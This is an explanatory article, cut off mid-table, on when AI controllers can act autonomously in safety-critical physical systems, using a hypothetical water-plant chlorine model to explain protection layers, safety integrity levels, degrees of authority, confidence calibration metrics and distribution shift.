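# When can AI systems safely act autonomously in safety-critical physical systems?

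## What does it mean for an AI system to act on its own in a physical system?

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people or cause serious physical damage. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) lists flight controls, train brakes, reactor shutdown systems, power grids and water treatment among its examples. Computers run nearly all of these systems. Engineers call those computers and the devices attached to them operational technology (OT). NIST, the US standards institute, defines OT as programmable equipment that interacts with the physical environment or manages devices that do. An AI system acts autonomously in a safety-critical system when it carries out a physical action, such as opening a valve or slowing a motor, without a person first approving that action.

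### The control loop

Most industrial control works as a loop. A sensor measures a physical property, such as pressure or flow, and sends the reading to a controller. The controller compares the reading with a target, called the set point, and works out a correction. An actuator (such as a valve, pump, breaker or motor) carries out the correction, the process responds, and the sensor measures the result. Operators watch the process on a screen, where they can also change the set points. Loops can be nested, with one loop supplying the set point for another.

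According to NIST, the cycle times of these control loops range from milliseconds to minutes. Nobody could approve each correction in the fastest loops, which is one reason automatic controllers exist. Machines such as household thermostats have long acted without approval. AI changes how the controller determines its correction and how well people can predict it.

In a hypothetical drinking-water plant, a trained model sets the chlorine pump every five minutes, using sensor readings of the flow, the temperature and the chlorine still present after treatment. Too little chlorine leaves some microbes alive, and too much makes the water unpleasant and eventually harmful. The model makes about 105,000 decisions a year, so at an illustrative rate of one badly wrong decision in 10,000, it would set ten or eleven bad doses a year. Most of them would probably do no harm, because five minutes of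 badly dosed water would mix with hours of good water in a storage tank between the pump and the town. The tank would not dilute a long run of bad doses in the same way.

### Layers of protection

Every well-designed plant has layers of protection beyond the control loop. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, notes that designers normally build the basic control system for flexible operation and high production, and that its failures often lead to accidents. In the water plant, an alarm sounds when the chlorine reading leaves its normal range, and an operator is supposed to respond. If the reading crosses a more extreme limit, a separate device with its own sensor and wiring closes the outlet valve. That device performs a safety function, which means it brings the equipment to a safe condition whatever the main controller is doing. Chemical plants also have relief valves, fire walls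 and evacuation plans.

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes the main standards here, calls each of these a protection layer. The first edition of its process-industry standard, IEC 61511, defines the term as any independent mechanism that reduces risk by control, prevention or mitigation (IEC, 2003). Independence is the most important part of this definition. If the model and the outlet valve both depend on one chlorine sensor, and that sensor sticks at a normal value, the model underdoses and the valve stays open. The standard requires designers to look for such common causes of failure, including dirt that could plug both a relief valve and a sensor.

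It also limits how reliable designers may assume each layer to be. They may not assume that a control system not built to the safety standard fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours, or roughly eleven years. An alarm with a human response can count for at most a tenfold reduction in risk. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* treats any larger claim as a claim about a full safety system that includes the operator.

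Suppose the water plant's control system fails dangerously once in eleven years, the operator misses one alarm in ten, and the outlet valve fails to close one time in a hundred. If these three layers fail independently, dangerous water leaves the plant about once in 11,000 years (11 × 10 × 100). But if the failure of one sensor disables all three, dangerous water leaves the plant about as often as that sensor fails.

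The dosing model is in the innermost layer, with ordinary control. An AI system that took over the alarm or the outlet valve would pose a much harder problem, because the plant's safety would then depend on it to catch failures elsewhere.

### Hazard, risk and safe state

Safety engineers give "hazard", "risk" and "safe" precise meanings. A hazard is a potential source of harm, so a tank of chlorine is a hazard even if nothing ever goes wrong with it. Risk combines how often harm occurs with how severe it is. No system has zero risk, so the National Academies count a system as safe once its risk falls below what society tolerates in that setting. For example, people accept more risk in a military aircraft than in the same aircraft carrying passengers.

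A safe state is a condition in which equipment can remain without causing harm. An operator can put a furnace in one by shutting off the fuel and letting it cool. An aircraft has no comparable state until it lands. A power grid must continuously balance supply and demand, and NIST describes how the loss of one large generating unit can cause cascading blackouts that spread to refineries, pipelines and water treatment. The IEC definition covers such cases with a note that some safe states exist only while something keeps controlling the process.

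This difference determines how an engineer can guard against an AI controller that may be unreliable. A simple device can cut the furnace's fuel whenever the AI's output looks wrong, which usually results in lost production. But whatever takes over from the AI in an aircraft has to be able to fly it.

The water plant falls in between. Stopping only the dosing pump is dangerous because untreated water keeps flowing. Stopping the pump and closing the outlet is safe for as long as the tank can supply the town, say twelve hours. After that, the town and its fire brigade have no water.

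### How rarely a safety function may fail

IEC 61508, the general standard behind IEC 61511, grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. Rausand's *Reliability of Safety Systems* gives two scales for these levels. One is for functions needed no more than about once a year, such as closing an emergency shutdown valve, and limits the chance of failure each time the function is needed. The other is for functions in frequent or constant use and limits dangerous failures per hour. The last column of the table below converts the hourly rates into years.

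| Level | Chance of failing on demand | Dangerous failures per hour | Average years between dangerous failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 114 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 to 114,000 |

In the National Academies' examples, traffic lights might need safety integrity level (SIL) 1 and an airliner's electronic flight controls SIL 4. No single system may be given a target likelihood of failure below the SIL 4 range. A draft of the standard's third edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), keeps that limit on the grounds that it represents what relatively complex systems can currently achieve.

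If the water plant had no alarm or outlet valve, a dangerous dose would reach the town even if nothing else failed, and the model would be performing a safety function continuously. Even SIL 1, the most lenient grade, would allow at most one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, or one in 1.2 million decisions at 12 decisions an hour. The illustrative error rate of one in 10,000 would be 120 times that limit if every error were dangerous.

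This scale is awkward to apply to AI. Random failures occur when, for example, a part wears out, and engineers can estimate their rate from large numbers of similar parts. Systematic failures result from mistakes in the specification, design or software, and they recur whenever the same conditions return. IEC holds that engineers cannot estimate a statistical rate for systematic failures in the same way, and the 2025 draft instead lets them claim a target once they have met all the standard's requirements for avoiding and controlling such faults. A trained model's errors look much more like systematic failures. A dosing model that misreads the cloudy water of a spring thaw will tend to misread it on every cycle until the thaw ends, and again the next year. The SIL bands set how rare dangerous failures must be, but not how to show that a trained model meets them.

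### Kinds of controller

"AI" covers controllers that vary a lot in how fully an engineer can check them. Fixed automation follows rules that people wrote, such as opening a valve when the pressure passes a set value, and an engineer can read every rule. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies, classifies even this as a non-learning type of AI.

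A narrow learned controller derives its behaviour from data. Some developers train one by reinforcement learning, in which the program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each and gradually learns a policy, a mapping from observed conditions to control actions. The chlorine model is a narrow learned controller. Nobody can read its reasoning as a list of rules, but it takes a few numbers as input and outputs one, so engineers can plot its behaviour over much of its range and keep its output within fixed limits. CISA reports that some modern industrial controllers already run small trained models for tasks such as detecting anomalies and balancing loads.

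Robot policies take camera images and an instruction in ordinary language ("put the cap back on the pipe") and turn them into movements of an arm or a vehicle. There are far too many possible images to list, and a change in lighting may matter as much as a change in the task. Limits on speed, force and reach still work, but they do not check whether the robot has picked up the right cap.

An LLM agent uses a large language model to plan, then acts through software tools. For example, it could read the water plant's maintenance log, look up the pump's manual and write a new set point into the control system. It can take any action its tools allow. Developers usually build some randomness into a language model's output, so the same readings can lead to different actions. CISA places predictive models mostly near the machinery and language models mostly in the business network, where they work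 on data exported from the plant. CISA strongly advises against letting language models make safety decisions.

### Degrees of authority

A plant owner can give any of these controllers more or less authority. In 1978, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up a ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea equipment. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces later scales back to it, including the car industry's levels of automated driving and recent schemes for AI agents. The original list, reproduced in GSAW (2020), starts with a human doing the entire task. Near the top, the computer acts and then reports to the human only if asked. At the tenth level, it decides and acts on its own and ignores the human. For physical equipment, four degrees of authority cover most of the important differences.

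The AI may only advise, displaying a dose and leaving the operator to decide whether to enter it. It may act after approval, moving the pump once the operator presses a button. It may act unless vetoed, changing the dose after, say, sixty seconds if nobody objects. Or it may act alone, and the operator learns of the change afterwards, if at all.

The difference between approval and veto is bigger than the wording suggests. If the operator falls asleep, an approval rule blocks every action, while a veto rule permits them all. But approval at the water plant requires 288 button presses a day, and a person who presses a button that often may stop reading the screen.

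A more capable AI system need not have more authority to act. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from what the system can do. They describe an agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day without supervision, and a far more capable agent that asks its user before it proceeds. Authority can also vary within a single task. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, distinguish gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, and a designer can automate each to a different degree. Their criteria for how much to automate include how serious an action's consequences are.

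Because of that criterion, a safety engineer learns little from hearing that a system is "autonomous". A model could, on its own, trim the chlorine dose by two per cent or open a bypass that sends untreated water into the mains. A small trim does little damage if it is wrong, and the model can reverse it five minutes later, but opening the bypass can't be undone once people have drunk the water.

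How quickly a fault causes harm matters separately from how severe or reversible the harm is. Engineers call the time between a fault and the harm it causes, if nobody intervenes, the process safety time. A human veto is useful when that time is hours, as with the water plant's tank, but it may be impossible to use in time on a grid that is losing its balance within seconds. NIST's design considerations for OT include both that human oversight is essential in most safety-critical operations and that humans may be unable to meet the timing that control requires.

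It therefore makes more sense to authorise particular kinds of action under stated conditions than to authorise a system as a whole. The water company might let the model change the dose by up to five per cent per cycle without approval, require approval for larger changes, and give it no connection to the outlet valve. The company would also need to limit the total change over an hour, because twelve consecutive increases of five per cent would raise the dose by about 80 per cent.

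## What does a model's confidence score mean, and how is its calibration measured?

A water company might let its model make small dose changes alone only when the model's confidence score is at least 95 per cent, and refer the rest to the operator. A confidence score is the probability that a model assigns to its own output being right. The company's rule works only if decisions with a score of 95 per cent are right about 95 per cent of the time. The score doesn't guarantee this, so engineers have to measure how often those decisions are right.

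The engineers first have to decide what counts as a right dose. Suppose they count a dose as right if an independent analyser, half an hour downstream, reads within a narrow target band. Errors will then be far more common than badly wrong doses, because they include near misses, which are mostly harmless. The analyser has to be independent of the plant's main chlorine sensor, which supplies the model's input. If that sensor sticks and is also used to check the doses, the engineers will record the resulting bad doses as right.

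### Where the scores come from

Many models choose from a fixed list of options, such as lowering, keeping or raising the dose. A neural network computes a raw number, called a logit, for each option. The softmax function raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total, which gives positive numbers that add up to 1. Logits of 4, 1 and 0 become about 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02, and the largest is the model's confidence.

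A model's confidence scores look like probabilities, but they can be far from its real success rate. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found that the networks of the time were more accurate than older ones but much more overconfident. They suggest that once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can improve its training score further only by raising its confidence. However, Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, cites later work in which some newer network designs were among the best calibrated.

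A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) it writes. The product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole answer. This product shrinks with each added token, so developers often adjust for length.

Engineers can also base a confidence score on agreement. They train several models from different random starting points, or sample one language model many times, and count how often the outputs match. If 18 of 20 samples propose the same dose, the score is 90 per cent. With text, someone also has to decide which differently worded answers mean the same thing. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that agents with similar training may agree because they share errors. For example, five chlorine models trained on records from the same faulty sensor could all propose the same bad dose.

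Users can also ask a language model to state its confidence as a percentage. This works even when the vendor doesn't give customers token probabilities, but the percentages tend to be too high. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models, all since superseded, on six sets of questions. The models stated an average confidence of 88 per cent and were right 79 per cent of the time.

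Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) report in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that the same model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and badly calibrated stated percentages, or the reverse. They also report that the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant tends to harm calibration, even when it improves accuracy.

### What calibration means

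A model is calibrated if, for every score p that it gives,

P(right | score = p) = p.

In a calibrated model, 80 per cent of all decisions with a score of 0.8 should be right. Calibration describes a collection of decisions, so the outcome of a single decision, such as a dose, cannot show that 0.8 was the correct score for it.

Suppose engineers check 1,000 of the chlorine model's decisions, about three and a half days' worth, and the model gives only three different scores.

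| Stated confidence | Decisions | Right | Share right | Gap | Gap × share of all decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 700 | 630 | 90% | 0.05 | 0.035 |
| 80% | 200 | 164 | 82% | 0.02 | 0.004 |
| 60% | 100 | 45 | 45% | 0.15 | 0.015 |

A reliability diagram plots these results, with confidence on the horizontal axis and the share of correct predictions on the vertical axis. If the model were perfectly calibrated, every point would lie on the diagonal. The points for 95 and 60 per cent fall below it, so the model is overconfident at those levels. The point for 80 per cent is slightly above it, so the model is slightly underconfident there.

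Most models give scores anywhere between 0 and 1, so engineers sort similar scores into groups called bins, often ten or fifteen, and plot the share of correct decisions in each bin against the bin's average confidence. A plain diagram doesn't show how many decisions are in each bin, so a point based on five decisions looks as reliable as one based on 5,000.

If a share a of n decisions is right, the standard error of that share is √(a(1 − a)/n), which comes to about 1, 3 and 5 percentage points for the three groups. The two-point gap at 80 per cent could easily be chance, while the gaps at 95 and 60 per cent are about four and three standard errors wide. This calculation assumes that the errors are independent.

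### Expected calibration error

The most common summary of a reliability diagram is the expected calibration error (ECE). It is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of decisions in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |a_b − c_b|

Here n_b is the number of decisions in bin b, N is the total number of decisions, a_b is the share of the bin's decisions that were correct, and c_b is the bin's average confidence. For the chlorine model, the ECE is 0.035 + 0.004 + 0.015 = 0.054, so its confidence differs from its success rate by 5.4 percentage points on average.

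ECE ignores the direction of each gap, so an underconfident model can have the same ECE as an overconfident one. Michael and colleagues therefore also report average confidence minus average accuracy. The chlorine model's average confidence is 88.5 per cent and its average accuracy is 83.9 per cent, so it is overconfident by 4.6 percentage points overall.

If ten of the 70 errors at 95 per cent confidence came from one sensor fault, on ten doses in a row, the ECE would still be 0.054. It would be the same if those ten errors were scattered over three days, because the formula does not account for when or why errors happen. The difference could be large for the town, because the storage tank dilutes scattered bad doses much better than a fifty-minute run of them.

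If ten decisions each have an independent 5 per cent chance of error, the chance that all ten are wrong is 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion, but a single stuck sensor can cause all ten errors. The other common measures of confidence don't account for such shared causes either, because they also average over decisions one at a time.

### Calibrated but useless

A second model could be perfectly calibrated on these data, with an ECE of zero, by giving every dose a score of 83.9 per cent, the average success rate. But the company couldn't use its scores to choose which doses to let through, because every dose would pass a threshold of 80 per cent and none would pass a threshold of 95 per cent.

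This second model lacks discrimination, which is how well scores separate right outputs from wrong ones. Discrimination is usually measured by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen right decision has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. The constant model has an AUROC of 0.5. The original chlorine model's 839 right and 161 wrong decisions form 135,079 pairs, and its AUROC is 0.69.

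AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a model can do well on it while its percentages are badly wrong. For example, in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, an OpenAI model, choose unsolved mathematics problems that it gave itself at least a 50 per cent chance of solving. On the 87 problems that remained after an audit, its average stated chance of success was 62 per cent. It solved nine, or 10 per cent, and its ECE was 0.513.

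However, its AUROC was 0.714. It solved four of the 17 problems to which it had given at least a 75 per cent chance, and five of the other 70. The scores would have helped someone decide which problems to try first, but would have badly misled anyone who relied on an "80 per cent". The AUROC is a rough figure because it is based on only nine successes, and these were not all independent, since several of the problems were solved by the same method.

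The water company's rule needs discrimination to pick out the doses that require an operator. It also needs calibration, because otherwise the company doesn't know what error rate it has accepted by setting the threshold at 95 per cent.

### The Brier score and log loss

Two older measures reward both properties at once. The Brier score, which weather forecasters have used since 1950, takes the difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), squares it and averages over all decisions. Lower is better. When many decisions share the same score, the average splits exactly into two parts:

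Brier = Σ (n_b / N) × (c_b − a_b)² + Σ (n_b / N) × a_b(1 − a_b)

The first part measures miscalibration. The second, which statisticians call refinement, shrinks as the groups' success rates move towards 0 or 1, which happens when the scores separate right from wrong more sharply. The chlorine model's Brier score is 0.121, of which 0.004 is miscalibration and 0.117 is refinement. Correcting its percentages perfectly would therefore only lower the score to 0.117. To do much better, the model would need to get more doses right or give scores that better separate its good doses from its bad ones.

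Log loss is the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability that the model gave to what happened. It penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. An error at 95 per cent confidence has a log loss of 3.0, an error at 99.9 per cent has a loss of 6.9, and an error at 100 per cent has an infinite loss. The Brier scores for the same three errors are 0.90, 0.998 and 1. Log loss suits a setting where near-certain mistakes are the dangerous ones, but Lane points out that a single decision can dominate the average, which is a serious problem if some recorded outcomes are wrong.

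Both measures are proper scoring rules, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. The table compares the original chlorine model with the one that always gives 83.9 per cent.

| Measure | Best possible | Original model | Always 83.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0.054 | 0 |
| AUROC | 1 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Brier score | 0 | 0.121 | 0.135 |
| Log loss | 0 | 0.41 | 0.44 |

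Only ECE favours the useless model.

*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, July 2026) gave 15 language models 200 multiple-choice questions, asked for a percentage confidence with each answer, and used the Brier score as its main measure. Guessing among four options and stating 25 per cent every time would earn an expected score of 0.1875. Five models did worse than that. The best two, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.103, and the worst scored 0.367. One human volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105.

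ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that the most accurate model is not the best calibrated. That claim is thin, because the two models involved have the same Brier score to three decimal places, and the Brier score mixes calibration with accuracy anyway. The five models below the guessing baseline are stronger evidence, since some of them had reasonable accuracy. A user would have been better off ignoring their percentages.

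### Where ECE goes wrong

ECE depends on how the engineer chooses the bins. If the chlorine model's 95 and 80 per cent groups share a bin, the overconfidence of one partly cancels the underconfidence of the other, and the ECE falls from 0.054 to 0.046 on the same data. In *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) constructed a model whose scores are too high half the time and too low half the time within every bin. The errors cancel, so its binned error is 0 even though its true error is at least 0.49. They also tested a real image classifier. Its measured error was about 0.02 with 15 bins, but finer bins showed that the true error was at least twice as high.

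Finer bins have the opposite problem. Each one contains fewer decisions, so chance can make a model look less well calibrated than it is. If a perfectly calibrated model makes 20 decisions at 80 per cent confidence, the share it gets right will differ from 80 per cent by about seven percentage points on average. ECE counts that gap as error whether the share is too high or too low, so chance gaps in different bins don't cancel out. With 2,000 decisions in the bin, the average gap drops below one point. A vendor can therefore report a lower ECE than a competitor just by testing on more data. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) measured this bias in simulations and found that it varied with the sample size, the number of bins and how the bins were drawn.

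Overconfidence in one condition can also cancel out underconfidence in another, and no choice of bins fixes that. Suppose a model makes 200 decisions at 80 per cent confidence, half in clear water, with 98 right, and half in cloudy water, with 66 right. Overall, 164 are right, or 82 per cent, which is only two points from the stated confidence. The definition of calibration allows this because it averages over all decisions with the same score. But an operator who trusts the 80 per cent score when a storm clouds the water would see about 34 errors per 100 decisions instead of the expected 20.

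This pattern is likely in practice. Michael and colleagues found that language models were most overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. In the hardest version of a task about predicting lifespans, the models' average confidence was 34 per cent, but their actual chance of being right was under 10 per cent. One explanation, borrowed from research on people, is that difficulty changes accuracy more than confidence. For this reason alone, a model could look well calibrated on a test set drawn mostly from ordinary days at a plant.

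ECE is especially uninformative when confidence is very high. If a model's confidence is always 99.9 per cent but it is right 99 per cent of the time, it makes ten times as many errors as its confidence implies, yet its ECE is only 0.009. An ECE that low may be excellent for ordinary purposes, but safety engineers work with small failure probabilities, where a factor of ten separates one safety integrity level from the next.

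Even a large sample cannot guarantee an accurate estimate of ECE. Chatterjee and Barber (2026) show this in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* by adapting an earlier proof about a squared version of ECE. Their result applies to any model whose scores can take every value in some interval around a number c. For any estimator and any sample size, there is some possible pattern of data for which the estimate will be off on average by at least c(1 − c)/2, or 0.125 at c = 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. This is because such a model almost never gives exactly the same score twice, so there is no group of identical scores from which to calculate a success rate.

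Chatterjee and Barber prove that, for any one fixed model, their own estimate approaches the true value as data accumulate. The summary sometimes given, "no estimator is consistent without assumptions", is therefore a little too strong. But nobody can say in advance how much data will be enough without assuming something about the model, for example that its success rate changes smoothly as the score rises. That assumption is often reasonable, but a safety argument that relies on a measured ECE should state it.

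### Proposed repairs

Some methods reduce the bias while keeping the bins. Engineers can put the same number of decisions in each bin, which avoids nearly empty ones. They can also estimate how much of the measured gap is due to chance and subtract it, as Kumar and colleagues do with a formula from meteorology.

Chatterjee and Barber measure calibration without bins. They sort the decisions by score, subtract each decision's score from its outcome, multiply the two results in each neighbouring pair, and average the products over all pairs. Neighbours have almost the same score, and so almost the same calibration gap. Their chance variations are independent and average out to zero, which leaves approximately the squared gap.

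*V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) measures calibration by fitting a correction to the model's scores on part of the data and testing how much it improves the scores on the rest. A large improvement means the original scores were badly calibrated. The method can also report overconfidence and underconfidence separately.

On average, neither of these two estimates exceeds the true calibration error. A high estimate is therefore good evidence that a model is badly calibrated, but a low estimate is weaker evidence that it is well calibrated, which is what a safety case needs to show.

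A simpler way to avoid the mathematical limit is to let the model report only a few scores, such as 60, 80 or 95 per cent, because the limit applies to models whose scores fill an interval. Kumar and colleagues propose one such method, which fits a smooth curve to the scores and then replaces every score in a bin with the curve's average there. The model loses some fine distinctions between decisions, but engineers can count the success rate at each level directly, which seems worth the loss for a chlorine pump.

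Maximum calibration error is the largest gap in any bin, rather than the average gap. For the chlorine model, it is 0.15. Lane suggests it may suit safety-critical uses, but a bin with very few decisions can produce a large gap by chance.

Sumler, Devlin and colleagues (2025), in *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, argue that overconfidence should be penalised more than underconfidence, for example when a model judges whether it is safe for a plane to land. Their measure multiplies each gap by the log odds of the score, ln(c/(1 − c)). The chlorine model's five-point gap at 95 per cent is therefore penalised more per decision (0.147) than its fifteen-point gap at 60 per cent (0.061). The measure can't replace AUROC, because it gives 0 both for a perfect model and for one whose score is always 50 per cent.

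### What recalibration can and cannot do

Engineers can correct a model's miscalibrated scores without retraining the model. Temperature scaling divides every logit by one number, the temperature. A temperature above 1 makes the scores less confident. Platt scaling, an older method for yes-or-no predictions, replaces the logit z with az + b, so it can shift the logit as well as scale it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes temperature scaling as the special case in which b is zero. In both methods, engineers choose the values that give the lowest log loss on data the model did not train on.

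When Guo and colleagues applied temperature scaling to a 110-layer network that sorted images into 100 categories, its ECE fell from 16.5 to 1.3 per cent. The predicted categories stayed the same, because dividing all the logits by the same number doesn't change which is largest. Kumar and colleagues later showed that models corrected in these ways are less well calibrated than binned measurements suggest.

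We can treat each of the chlorine model's scores as the probability that the dose is right, so the logit of a score p is ln(p/(1 − p)). A temperature of 1.34 turns 95 per cent into 90 per cent, which matches the true rate. But it turns 80 per cent into 74 and 60 per cent into 57.5, when the true rates are 82 and 45. The ECE falls from 0.054 to about 0.029. No temperature could bring 60 per cent down to 45, because scores below 50 per cent have negative logits, and dividing a positive logit by a positive number never makes it negative. Platt scaling could, because it can also shift the logit.

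Neither method changes the order of these scores (as long as a is positive), so the AUROC stays at 0.69. Recalibration adds no information about individual decisions. The ten doses from the stuck sensor had the same score as 630 good ones, and after the correction all 640 score 90 per cent. To tell the two groups apart, the model would need new information, such as a reading from a second sensor.

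The correction also assumes that future decisions will resemble the ones used to fit it, so a temperature parameter fitted on data from a dry summer may be wrong for a spring thaw.

### What a calibration report should contain

Developers rarely report calibration, at least for language models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public technical reports for nine recent model families and found dozens of capability and safety results but no calibration figures. They note that most benchmarks already record, or could easily record, a confidence score for each answer and whether the answer was right, which are the data needed to calculate calibration.

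A useful report on the chlorine model would first define what counted as a right dose, which instrument was used to judge it, and whether the score was an output probability, a level of agreement or a stated percentage. It would give the dates and conditions of the test and confirm that none of the test decisions had been used to train or recalibrate the model. It would also explain how decisions with no usable score were treated. ffrench-Constant and colleagues counted each refusal as a random guess at 25 per cent confidence, because leaving refusals out would have made models that refuse the hardest questions look better than they were.

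The results should include a reliability diagram with the number of decisions and an error bar for every bin. Any ECE figure should come with the number and type of bins and the direction of the error (overconfidence or underconfidence). AUROC measures how well the scores separate good doses from bad ones. The Brier score and log loss are hard to interpret alone, so the report should print them next to the values for a model that always predicts the average success rate.

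The company also needs these figures separately for cloudy water, low flow and any other condition that makes dosing harder, and for scores above the threshold at which the model would act alone. Excellent average calibration across all scores doesn't help if the model is overconfident at 95 per cent and above, because no person will check those doses.

The report should count separate events as well as decisions. If ten of the 70 errors at 95 per cent confidence came from one stuck sensor, there were at most 61 independent failures, and the report should list the ten as one event with its cause and duration. Error bars should also account for related errors. Engineers often calculate error bars by bootstrapping, which means drawing many new samples at random from the test data and seeing how much the result varies. They should draw whole days instead of single decisions, so that runs of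 related errors stay together. A test of 1,000 consecutive decisions would cover only three or four days, far too few to draw from, so the test decisions should come from a whole year of operation.

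## Do confidence scores stay reliable in new conditions and over long tasks?

A calibration report covers the period in which engineers collected its data. If the water company measures its model's calibration over one year and lets the model act alone the next, it assumes the second year will resemble the first. Distribution shift, or dataset shift, is a difference between the conditions a model was trained or tested on and those it now operates in.

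### Why old measurements stop applying

Distribution shift can spoil calibration without any change in the model. Suppose again that doses with a score of 80 per cent are right 98 per cent of the time in clear water and 66 per cent of the time in cloudy water. If half of these doses go into each kind of water, 82 per cent are right overall. If nine out of ten go into cloudy water during a thaw, only 69 per cent are right. Engineers who had measured the two conditions separately could have predicted this drop.

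Sensor drift and ageing equipment are harder to predict, because they change which dose is right for a given set of readings. If deposits on the chlorine sensor make it read slightly high, the model gets the same readings as it would from well-dosed water, so its confidence score stays high. If the pump wears and delivers less chlorine at each setting, a setting that was right two years ago is now too low. The only sign of this among the model's inputs is a lower chlorine reading, which could have other causes.

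Engineers can catch slow changes by repeatedly comparing the model's scores with its success rate. The model makes 2,016 decisions a week. Suppose 70 per cent of them have a score of 95 per cent, but only 90 per cent of those succeed. The standard error of that success rate is about 0.8 percentage points, so the five-point fall would be obvious within a week, provided the errors are independent and the analyser checking the doses hasn't drifted too. The engineers could then recalibrate the scores on recent data.

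A rare fault may be over before the weekly check. Suppose one occurs for three hours a year, affecting 36 of about 105,000 decisions. Even if all 36 doses were wrong and had confidence scores of 95 per cent, they would raise the year's expected calibration error (ECE) by only about 0.0003. If the fault doesn't occur that year, there will be no data on the model's scores under that fault.

### Which methods held up on shifted images

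Some calibration methods work better than others when test data differ from training data. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks, several of them medical. Each task had one test set that resembled the training images and at least one that differed in a realistic way, such as mammograms from another scanner or tissue samples stained by another procedure. The researchers combined five training methods with ten methods of correcting a model's confidence scores afterwards.

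For single models, the most reliable way to correct confidence scores was to include some irrelevant photographs of textures, about a tenth as many as the ordinary images, when fitting the correction. This improved calibration on shifted images across all eight tasks, including medical ones whose images look nothing like the textures. Plain temperature scaling with the added textures did at least as well as a newer method designed for shift. When every method used the textures, the differences between them were not statistically significant.

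No category is right for a photograph of a texture, so including textures probably makes the correction lower the model's confidence in general. That would also explain why, on five of the eight tasks, better calibration on shifted images tended to come with worse calibration on familiar ones. A similar correction at the water plant might work well during the thaw but make the system refer many good doses to the operator on ordinary days.

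Changes to training also helped. Label smoothing trains a network towards a target of about 95 per cent for the right category instead of 100, and entropy regularisation rewards it for spreading its probability more widely. Among models whose scores were not corrected after training, those trained with both methods had the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks. On two tasks, their ECE was half that of models trained the ordinary way. When the researchers did correct the scores, no training method was consistently better than the ordinary one.

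Whichever correction the researchers used, calibration also improved when they started from a foundation model, a large model already trained on a broad collection of images, or averaged the predictions of three models. Averaged models were best calibrated under shift when temperature scaling was applied to each model before averaging. Adding the textures often made their calibration worse.

Roschewitz and colleagues also tested a method that adjusts the temperature for each image based on how much it differs from familiar ones. It helped a lot on the mammograms, made little difference on many tasks and made results worse on the tissue samples with some corrections. None of these models acted on its answers. A controller's mistakes can change what its sensors measure next, which an experiment on separate images can't reproduce.

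### Lowering confidence when something looks wrong

A confidence score may not reflect a change in conditions. Mao, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction*, using a small self-driving car on an indoor track about 20 metres around. A neural network used a single camera image to estimate the probability that the car would still be safely near its path up to 50 time steps later.

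The researchers then darkened the scene, blurred the image, delayed and froze the camera feed, or disturbed the steering and throttle commands to imitate worn actuators. The network's AUROC for separating safe from unsafe moments fell from 0.94 in normal driving to between 0.68 and 0.77, but its confidence stayed about the same. The confidence scores distinguished normal from abnormal conditions barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.54.

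Mao and colleagues therefore took a warning from elsewhere. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it. One trained only on normal driving rebuilds unfamiliar images badly, so the size of its error can serve as an anomaly score. A second score measured unusual patterns in the steering and in a model's predictions of what the camera would see next. Both scores ran from 0 to 1, and together they raised the temperature used to correct the network's confidence:

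T = T₀ × exp(w₁ × image anomaly + w₂ × motion anomaly)

T₀ is the ordinary temperature, fitted on normal driving, and w₁ and w₂ are weights fitted partly on artificially corrupted data. None of the four test conditions appeared in those data. If the anomaly scores raise the temperature from 1 to 2, confidence falls from 95 to 81 per cent. If both scores are zero, the method is just temperature scaling. The researchers also averaged the network's predictions over each image and eight slightly altered copies.

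| Correction | Average ECE over the four abnormal conditions |
|---|---|
| None | 0.274 |
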